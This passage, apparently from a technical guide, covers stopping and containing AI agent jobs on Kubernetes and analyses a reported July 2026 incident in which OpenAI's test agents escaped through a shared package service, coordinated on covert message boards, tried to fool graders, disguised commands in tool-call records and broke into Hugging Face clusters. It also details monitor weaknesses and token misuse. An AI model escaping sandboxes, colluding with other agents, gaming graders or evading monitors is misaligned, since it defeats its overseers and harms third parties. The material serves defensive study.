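IT Brief UK also describes an agent that divided a forbidden task into small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. A monitor that checked each tool call separately could have missed this, so the monitor needs to read long stretches of the conversation. It is expensive to run because it has to process roughly as much text as the agents produce. The agent eventually kept to its limits. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

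Before July 2026, OpenAI focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than on research workloads such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI claims in its incident report that its current system would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before its models breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the models involved were very open in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it already knew what had happened. It gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning would have stood out or arrived among hundreds of others. Staff would also have had to act on the warning, and a later section describes how they responded to alerts from other tools in June and July.

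OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, may be harder to monitor in this way. The documentation OpenAI published with the model in September 2026 reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

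OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors in adversarial tests, though in most of those tests it had instructed the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its tests, Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident. An operator running Astra might therefore face fewer incidents but miss a larger share of them.

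Such a decline would be hard to notice from the alarms alone. If the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate caught only 60% of misbehaving pods instead of 95%, it would raise six true alarms a day instead of nine or ten, still among about 1,000 false ones. The operator has to stage misconduct and measure how much of it the monitor catches to find out how well the monitor works on a new model.

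## Stopping a job

An operator who decides that an alarm is real usually starts by deleting the job's pods. But deletion gives the program some warning, and a controller may start a new copy, so stopping a job permanently takes more than one step.

### How Kubernetes ends a pod

Suppose an operator deletes a coding agent's pod at 14:00:00 and leaves the grace period at its default of 30 seconds. Kubernetes describes the steps that follow:

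1. The API server writes the deadline of 14:00:30 into the pod's record, and listings show the pod as "Terminating".
2. The kubelet on the pod's node sees the change. If the pod's specification includes a preStop hook, typically a clean-up command, the kubelet runs it inside the container.
3. The container runtime sends a termination signal, normally SIGTERM, to the main process in each container. This asks the program to finish its work and exit.
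4. At 14:00:30 the runtime sends a kill signal, SIGKILL, to every process still running in the pod. A program can ignore SIGTERM but not SIGKILL.
5. The kubelet reports that the containers have ended, and the API server removes the pod's record.

Whoever submits a job normally chooses its grace period and its hook. A training job might reasonably need ten minutes to save its progress, but a hostile program could use that time to copy data or delete its traces. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again.

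The operator can set a shorter grace period when deleting the pod, and one second is a better choice than zero. Zero forces the deletion, so the API server removes the pod's record without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the process has ended. With one second, the process ends almost as quickly, but the record stays until the kubelet confirms that it has ended.

A logging sidecar can record most of the shutdown, because Kubernetes signals sidecars to stop only after the main containers have stopped. If the main program uses up the whole grace period, Kubernetes kills all the remaining containers together soon afterwards, and the sidecar may not have time to send its last entries.

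### Why deletion may not end the job

The controllers for Deployments and Jobs both replace deleted pods. Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that the Job controller by default creates the replacement as soon as deletion begins, so the old and new copies can run side by side during the grace period. The Job controller stops after six retries by default, while a Deployment's controller keeps replacing pods indefinitely. Killing only the process, as Tetragon can, is even less effective if the pod's restart policy makes the kubelet restart the container.

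Deleting the Job object normally deletes its pods too. But Kubernetes has an option that leaves the pods running, so an operator should check that they have gone.

A pod is harder to stop when its node is unreachable. If a node loses its connection to the control plane but stays switched on, and an operator deletes a pod there, the kubelet does not receive the instruction and the pod remains "Terminating". According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, the pod's record disappears only if the kubelet reconnects and finishes the deletion, someone deletes the node's own record, or someone forces the deletion of the pod. Deleting records does not kill the process, which may keep running indefinitely.

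A forced deletion also frees the pod's name. The controller of a StatefulSet, an object for pods that need fixed names and storage, can then start a second pod with the same name while the first is still running. If both pods write to the same training files, they may corrupt the files. To be sure that the process has stopped, the operator has to switch off the machine through the cloud provider or the machine's management hardware.

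### Seven ways to contain a job

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, apart from the default grace period.

| Action | Speed | Reach | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the Job object | About 30 seconds by default | All its running pods | Job object and persistent volumes, but not memory or temporary files |
| Scale a Deployment to zero | About 30 seconds by default | All its pods | Deployment and persistent volumes, but not memory or temporary files |
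| Isolate pods by network rule | Seconds | New connections, and sometimes open ones | Everything, unless the job erases it |
| Cordon a node | Seconds | Only pods not yet placed there | Everything, unless the job erases it |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to hours | Services that recognise the revocation | Everything, unless the job erases it |
| Rebuild a node | Minutes to hours | Every process on the node | Only what the operator copied first |
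| Shut down the cluster | Minutes to hours | Every tenant's jobs on it | Persistent volumes and records stored elsewhere |

Suspension suits batch jobs because it changes the desired state. Kubernetes' *KEP-2232*, the design document for the feature, specifies that the controller deletes all of the Job's active pods, so the program is stopped rather than frozen. When someone resumes the Job, new pods start and can continue only from progress that the program saved to storage. Resuming also resets the time limit, so if an operator suspends an agent 90 minutes into a two-hour limit, the agent gets another two hours when it resumes.

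Other software may undo a suspension or a scale-down. Kueue starts and stops jobs through the same suspension setting, so the operator should deactivate the job in Kueue as well. Many organisations also use a program that copies settings from a code repository to the cluster, and it could restore the old number of pods.

Isolating a pod preserves the most evidence, including the contents of its memory, but it is easy to get wrong. A new policy that allows nothing does not cancel an old one that allows the package mirror. The operator has to change the pod's labels so that the old policy no longer selects it, or use a deny rule in Cilium or the Admin tier. Changing the labels may also detach the pod from its Deployment, whose controller then starts a replacement that is not isolated. Operators can deliberately detach the suspect pod this way and then scale the Deployment to zero, which stops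 every other copy while the isolated pod keeps running for investigators.

Connections that were already open may continue after a job is isolated. Kindnet, a network plugin from the Kubernetes project, checks the first packet of each connection against the rules and applies the result to the rest, so an upload that began before the isolation could continue. An isolated job can also keep computing and exchanging traffic with its own node.

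Cordoning a node tells the scheduler not to place new pods there. Cordoning alone doesn't contain a suspect job, but it keeps other tenants' new work off a machine that investigators want to examine. Draining the node also evicts the pods already on it, which interrupts unrelated jobs too. If a job has gained root access to the node, the operator can no longer trust any program there and should copy the disk, and the memory if possible, before rebuilding the node.

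Shutting down the cluster requires stopping its nodes. If the operator switches off only the control plane, the containers keep running and the operator can no longer stop them in the normal way.

### What outlives a stopped job

Even after its last process has ended, a job may have left behind:

- tokens and passwords that it copied or issued;
- files in shared stores, including messages or programs for other jobs;
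- copies of data outside the cluster, which nobody can reliably recall;
- accounts it created in other systems;
- processes elsewhere, such as pods it started or programs on rented machines.

The audit log helps with the last two items, but only for accounts and pods inside Kubernetes. The operator can search it for every object that the job's identity created, then for everything those objects created, and so on until no new objects appear. The operator has to search other systems separately.

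Files left by a stopped job can be both evidence and a danger. Kubernetes keeps the storage volumes of a StatefulSet's deleted pods so that people can copy data off them, and a later pod may attach the same volume with harmful files still on it. OpenAI reports that agents in a July evaluation found key material that earlier activity had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need any process from the earlier activity to be running. To contain the incident, OpenAI's responders had to stop pods and remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

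### A token that outlasts its pod

Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that the token Kubernetes places in a pod by default becomes invalid when someone deletes the pod. This holds even for a forced deletion on an unreachable node, so a process that keeps running there can no longer use that token to access the API server. These tokens last one hour by default, according to Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement*.

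A token that is not tied to a pod can remain valid after the pod is killed. Suppose an agent's service account has permission to issue tokens. At 14:00 the agent issues one that is valid for an hour and tied only to the account, and sends it to a machine that can reach the API server. An alarm goes off immediately, and by 14:01 the operator has killed the pod. The pod's own token no longer works, but the one the agent sent works until 15:00. At ten requests a second, its holder could send 35,400 requests in the remaining 59 minutes.

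Kubernetes has no command that cancels one such token. The operator can delete the service account, which invalidates all its tokens but also cuts off every other pod that uses the account, or remove the account's permissions. If the permissions are removed, the API server will refuse the copied token's requests, and the audit log can record where they come from, which may lead investigators to the machine that holds the token. An operator who ties a token to a Secret object when issuing it can later revoke that token alone by deleting the Secret.

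Revoking a token in Kubernetes does not always end access to other systems. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without checking with the API server that it is still valid. If the agent has exchanged its token for a cloud credential, that credential has its own lifetime, and the operator has to revoke it with the cloud provider. Administrators can still create service account tokens that never expire.

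### What a false stop costs

Stopping a harmless job wastes the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. It also leaves machines idle while a person reviews the alarm and the job restarts. The cost is roughly:

cost of a false stop = cost per hour × (hours of lost work + hours of review + hours to restart)

A hypothetical training run uses 4,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, or $10,000 an hour in total, and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping it at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average and at most an hour. If review takes an hour and restarting takes half an hour, the average false stop wastes two hours and costs $20,000. Without checkpoints, a stop after ten days would lose 240 hours of work and cost about $2.4 million.

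A graceful stop may lose even less work if the program can save a checkpoint after receiving SIGTERM. Saving a large model may take longer than the default 30 seconds, but a longer grace period gives a hostile job more time to run.

An automatic stop is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes on average:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm the job would do before a person could respond, and C is the cost of a false stop. The table shows how large H must be to justify an automatic stop with each of the two detectors from the previous section, whose alarms were real 0.9% and 49% of the time. It uses an assumed cost of $5 for a false stop of a single agent.

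| Job | Cost of a false stop | Harm needed if 0.9% of alarms are real | Harm needed if 49% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | $5 | $550 | $5.20 |
| Training run with hourly checkpoints | $20,000 | $2.2 million | $21,000 |
| Training run without checkpoints, after ten days | $2.4 million | $266 million | $2.5 million |

An agent with access to customer data could easily do $550 worth of harm in half an hour, so stopping it automatically makes sense even with the poor detector. For the training run, the same detector should only alert a person. With ten false stops a day, the run would lose about 20 of every 24 hours, and the operator would probably turn the detector off.

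Operators often have options between stopping a whole run and leaving it alone. If a run doesn't need the internet, an automatic rule can block its outside connections and leave the traffic between its pods open, so a false alarm does almost no harm. In a reinforcement learning system that gives each rollout its own Job object, as Agent Lightning does, the operator can stop one suspicious rollout and let the rest of the training continue.

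The formula is limited because nobody can reliably put a price on the theft of a model's weights or an attack on another company. Operators may reasonably stop a job at much lower odds when the harm would be irreversible. An intruder who can make other tenants' jobs look suspicious can also use automatic stops to shut those jobs down.

Humans should normally decide whether to rebuild nodes or shut down a cluster, since both actions affect uninvolved tenants and can destroy evidence. But if every disruptive decision is left to humans, the job keeps running while the people responsible are asleep.

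### OpenAI's rules for pausing

In its August 2026 report on the July intrusions, OpenAI said its reasoning monitors now notify security and research staff, which OpenAI aims to have happen within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Staff who receive a page can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

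OpenAI was still developing two further measures. One would end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page within "a short period of time", which OpenAI did not define. The other would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. OpenAI was also working out which behaviour should trigger which response, and who has the authority to order a stop.

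The pause rule is sensible because it requires those who want to continue to justify doing so. Evaluations are usually cheaper to repeat than large training runs, which is another reason to stop them on fairly weak evidence. But even if everything goes to plan, an hour could pass between the monitor flagging activity and the pause, on top of any delay before the monitor detects it. Until the automatic stop exists, the rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI published no figures on how often staff met the 30-minute goal or how many pauses turned out to be unnecessary.

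OpenAI's experience supports the plan to halt workloads by type. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models behind the intrusions, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. On Kubernetes, a tool that halts workloads by type would need reliable labels for each job's model and purpose. An admission policy should set these labels, because an agent that can choose its own could keep its pods off the list of jobs to stop.

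### Actions that a restarted agent repeats

An agent that is stopped and restarted can repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world. Fussell (2026), in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*, describes an agent that handles customer refunds. A sandbox can restore the agent's environment, but it keeps no record of which steps the agent completed. If an operator suspends the agent just after it sends an $80 refund and before it records the refund in its files, the agent may send the refund again when it resumes.

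A snapshot of the agent's memory doesn't solve this, because an agent restored from a snapshot taken before the refund has no record of sending it and may send it again. The same problem can arise when nobody stops the job. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a Job set to run a single pod once may occasionally start the same program twice. Kubernetes may also re-run a container unexpectedly after a kubelet restart or a connection problem.

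Fussell's remedy is durable execution, in which a separate system records each completed step and a restarted agent continues from the last one. He heads Diagrid, which sells software for this, but the problem he describes is real. Even with durable execution, if the agent stops after sending the refund but before the system records it, the restarted agent could send it again.

The payment service can prevent duplicate payments by requiring an identifier with each request and rejecting any identifier it has already processed. The identifier should come from the customer's dispute, not from the agent's text, because a language model may word its second request differently or choose a different amount. If an outside service doesn't offer this protection, a person should check what the agent has already done before resuming it.

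A hijacked agent's files also need to be checked for the planted instructions before it resumes, because if they are still there, it may immediately follow them again.

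## The July 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents gained administrator access to Kubernetes clusters at both companies. Both companies have published accounts, so outsiders can assess the performance of many of the controls described in earlier sections and see how people responded to the alerts. All times below are in UTC.

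### The test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do without them, which left the cluster's own controls as the main barrier.

Each run had its own container, which OpenAI meant to isolate from other runs and from the internet. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use a shared package service, an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory that could fetch files from outside.

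This service undermined the isolation in two ways. It gave the agents an indirect route to the internet, like the package mirror in the section on network connections. It also did not separate its users, and many runs shared one credential for it, so agents could leave messages there for each other. They could do that with the access that any agent needs to install packages, without exploiting a security flaw.

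### The warnings in May and June

Agents began asking each other for help through the package service on 12 May. On 26 May they used the service to reach the internet, and around the same time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action in response in its account.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in the package service and gained administrator access to it. The next day a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

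OpenAI does not explain this advice. The alarm may have looked harmless because port sweeps are common in hacking tests, but the responders already knew that the agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had intended. By the calculation in the previous section, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause.

### The outage, the repair and the restart

The agents kept using the package service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and added programs that could run commands. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

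A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable part of the service and limited the requests agents could make. These changes worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses that afternoon failed.

OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight, agents reached the internet again. They soon had a new message board, this time built from folder names instead of file contents. The repair had fixed one flaw in the package service, but the service was still shared and had a route to the internet, so the agents only needed to find another flaw.

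According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders who approved the repair did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. But the internal team had seen messages in May, and the responders had seen the board on 27 June.

These are the main intervals, calculated from OpenAI's published times:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents control the package service, 26 June | Responders open an incident, 5 July | Almost 9 days |
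| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Responders start stopping the runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Rebuilt service comes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Next alert that leads to a shutdown, 19 July | 11½ days |
| That alert, 19 July | Responders start stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The alarms did not cause the longest delay. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and not resumed it before understanding the message board, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face two weeks later.

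### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

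Many of the agents that joined the board had tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An operator could reduce this pressure by removing broken tasks, but a benchmark also needs some tasks that are merely too hard for current models, and the two are difficult to tell apart.

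Both companies describe the Hugging Face intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the passing answer for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

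The two accounts also differ on tampering with the record of tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. A reasoning monitor that read the disguised commands would be judging actions that never happened. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents could not alter, but neither account settles this.

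The investigation was independent but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the reading, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so the above account of the alerts and decisions comes only from OpenAI.

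### Into Hugging Face's production cluster

Hugging Face published its technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a commentary by the Italian technology company noze, breaks this total down by day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute.

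The agents entered through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users. Its workers ran as pods in a production cluster, and a malicious dataset made them disclose files and then run code. An operator might not expect such a pod to run strangers' programs, and so might not put it in a strict sandbox. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers.

From there, the agents moved mainly by using identities with more access than their roles required. One of the workers' service accounts could read a secret belonging to a connector, a program that gave access to other Kubernetes clusters. According to noze, a mistake in setting up the connector had placed its account in system:masters, the group whose members bypass authorisation. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in a single pod to administrative and node-level access across several clusters in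 under 13 hours.

Narrow permissions did stop one agent, which had taken over a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's node. These let it read the records of that node and its own pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets. Other agents used different credentials to reach secrets in the same company's clusters, so the permissions limited only what that one identity could reach.

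### Two accounts of administrator access

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the extent of the agents' administrator access differently. OpenAI's summary lists one cluster where the agents had administrator-equivalent access and a second where they created a privileged pod. Elsewhere it describes the access to the first cluster as "read-only inventory access", which would let the agents list its contents but not change them. According to noze's account of the Hugging Face timeline, the stolen connector credential gave full administrator rights in several clusters. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article from a security company that recovered some of the agents' files, also reports administrator access to multiple clusters.

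The accounts may describe different things. A credential can be valid for several clusters even if its holder uses it in only one, and OpenAI may have counted only actions it could confirm. The broader figure is safer to use when repairing the damage, and Hugging Face had to treat every cluster the credential gave access to as compromised until it had evidence to the contrary.

### Signals that nobody connected in time

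Several of Hugging Face's tools detected parts of the intrusion. According to noze, these included the monitoring of running programs and the system that collects security records. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, and the separate signals were not pieced together while the attack was under way.

This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, which credits language-model triage with connecting the signals and so revealing the intrusion. The most likely explanation is that triage did connect them, but late. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 on 11 July. The last recorded action was 46 hours later, mostly over a weekend, at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The disclosure does not give the time when triage flagged the intrusion, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay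 came before the alarm.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The wording suggests its weekend coverage was weaker before.

Hugging Face's logs were more useful than its alarms and contained much of the evidence. But the agents had encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reconstructing the encoding. An operator who searched only for readable secrets would therefore not have replaced all the stolen ones.

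Hugging Face says the agents did not alter its public models or datasets, and that its published packages and container images were clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets. An early version of the timeline said these datasets held solutions to the tests, while the version Schneier quotes says only that their names and files suggest a connection. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

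### The alert of 19 July

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported that identities belonging to the package service were making unusual requests. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they did most of the damage after the alert:

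- At 14:43 they stole credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to the security tool's own sensors.
- At 15:59 they took over a node by exploiting a recently published flaw in its kernel.
- At 16:48 they created another administrator account in the package service.
- At 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for its reasoning monitors. A similar limit on this alert would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. It would have worked only if someone had recognised the alert as serious, and at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.

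On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's talk at a security conference (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Both companies had been investigating the same intrusion.

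OpenAI also found that, from 9 July, agents had tried to replace a trusted container image in the package service with their own. They succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the false image. A signature check at admission, like the one in the earlier example, is designed to catch such substitutions, but it can only do so if the cluster that starts the container enforces it.

### Containment and redesign

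In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

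The redesign assumes that an attacker may compromise any single job, service or node. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Each sandbox has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox itself and one in the wider cluster. All research environments are to share a baseline of monitoring that covers identities, network traffic and the control plane. OpenAI is also adding sensors on nodes, decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them, and regular tests in which its own models try to break the controls.

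Some evidence from July suggests that independent layers help. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only through the package service. A second network layer with an exception for the same service would not have helped, so removing the package service from this environment was probably the more important change.

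The new design still includes a shared service that gives some workflows cached internet access. OpenAI's web cache was meant to let research jobs read web content under central control, but in May agents used it to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such supporting services, but it has published no test results showing whether the new design works.

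Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced credentials and introduced stricter admission controls, though it has not said which rules it added. The Baseline level of the Pod Security Standards would have blocked the privileged pods that agents created at both companies, unless an agent with administrator rights had deleted the rule first. According to noze, Hugging Face also began blocking pods from reaching the cloud metadata service.

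### How each layer performed

| Company | Layer | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandbox around each run | Failed | Agents took over the virtual machine around it |
| OpenAI | Block on direct internet access | Worked | It refused an agent's direct connection on 9 July |
| OpenAI | Package service as a safe substitute | Failed | Agents used flaws in it to reach the internet |
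| OpenAI | Separation of runs inside that service | Absent | Agents exchanged messages with ordinary access |
| OpenAI | Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Signalled without effect | Staff let the run continue |
| OpenAI | Reasoning monitor for these evaluations | Absent | OpenAI had concentrated on internal coding |
| OpenAI | Identity alert, 19 July | Worked, but late | It led to the shutdown |
| Hugging Face | Safe processing of datasets | Failed | A dataset ran code in production pods |
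| Hugging Face | Block on the metadata service | Absent | Pods could obtain their nodes' credentials |
| Hugging Face | Permissions of the node's identity | Worked | Kubernetes denied requests for secrets |
| Hugging Face | Permissions of the connector | Failed | One credential opened several clusters |
| Hugging Face | Separate security alerts | Signalled without effect | Nobody raised their priority in time |
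| Hugging Face | Language-model triage | Worked, but late | It connected the signals |

The table gives a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim, discussed in the section on alarms, that its current reasoning monitor would have given earlier warning. Two of the alerts were accurate and came early enough to at least limit the damage, but they failed because of what people did next.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

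On 30 July 2026 Anthropic also disclosed problems with its tests, which involved misconfigured evaluations. Operators can find a misconfigured boundary by testing it before a run. OpenAI's agents, however, defeated some controls that were working as designed by finding previously unknown flaws, which a test of the settings would not have revealed. Both kinds of failure may be fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

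### Familiar weaknesses or a new threat

Hugging Face concluded that the weaknesses were familiar. In passages that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and says a capable human could have exploited them too. The attack's volume was new. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but they tried enough routes to find one that worked, and the failures hid that route among thousands of events. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, rather than its techniques.

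Others think this understates the change. OpenAI calls the incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author lost control of an experiment.

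The first reading fits Hugging Face well. Narrower permissions for the connector and a block on the metadata service are standard advice, and either would have closed an important route. The reading fits OpenAI less well. Shared credentials and a slow response were ordinary mistakes, but the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the package service, including one soon after OpenAI repaired the first. An operator can't fix such flaws in advance by following a checklist.

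The agents' cooperation is even harder to explain as ordinary misconfiguration. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments to help the group with their findings, even though this was likely to spoil their own test results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Security teams often judge a job by what it could do alone, and OpenAI's environment treated each run as separate. Once the agents could communicate, all of them, including those that started days later, could use any credential or flaw that one of them found.

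Changing how the models behave could help, but probably not enough. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. With that reduction, the 700 attackers in July might have been about seven. That could still have been too many, because a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board for the other agents.

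## What an infrastructure owner or outside auditor can learn about a job

The public had to rely largely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the facts about the July intrusions, because the two companies held the records. The logs, sensors and alarms described so far all serve whoever administers the cluster. A cloud provider that rents out the machines knows much less about the jobs running on them. An outside auditor knows only what the operator hands over, unless the auditor can measure something independently.

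### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that providers can use to oversee AI work. The list is based on conversations with providers and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, network addresses | Yes | Much of it |
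| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Node measurements | Activity of GPU cores and memory | Some do | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | – |

Billing data alone can settle some questions. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time gives the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 GPUs for 30 days, and each can do 10^15 operations a second:

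10,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The provider would know that this customer could not have reached that threshold on these machines, whatever the job was. If measurements showed that the GPUs ran at 40% of their top speed, the estimate would fall to about 10^25 operations. But the customer could have done part of the same training run with another provider.

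### Telling training from serving

Training and inference put different loads on a GPU. Inference runs only a forward pass, which feeds text through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the model's numbers, and then an update, which makes the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much as inference on the same amount of text. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the update is the easiest part to recognise. Memory speed limits it, so the GPU's power draw dips briefly.

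In a large training run, all the GPUs compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Requests to a model server arrive irregularly, so its power use has no such pattern. A large training run also tends to use a nearly constant amount of computing power and exchange little data with the internet.

Researchers usually turn such differences into a classifier by collecting measurements from jobs of known types and training a program on them. Tang, Chen and colleagues published an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), with measurements from 3,430 labelled neural network training jobs on a university cluster. The task was to use 60 seconds of GPU data, such as power, temperature and memory use, to identify which of 26 network designs a job was training. Their best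 program, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), was right 93% of the time on data from the middle of a job but only 83% of the time on the first 60 seconds, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked whether a GPU is training a model at all, which is the more important question for oversight. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, including training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine standard measurements available on any recent NVIDIA GPU. A random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When it learned from eight of the GPU models and was tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate, whichever model was left out.

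### New and disguised jobs

A classifier that is 98% accurate still produces many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of samples from jobs that were not training. If a provider checked 10,000 GPUs that were all doing other work, it would get about 300 false alarms each time. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the next step is a report to a regulator.

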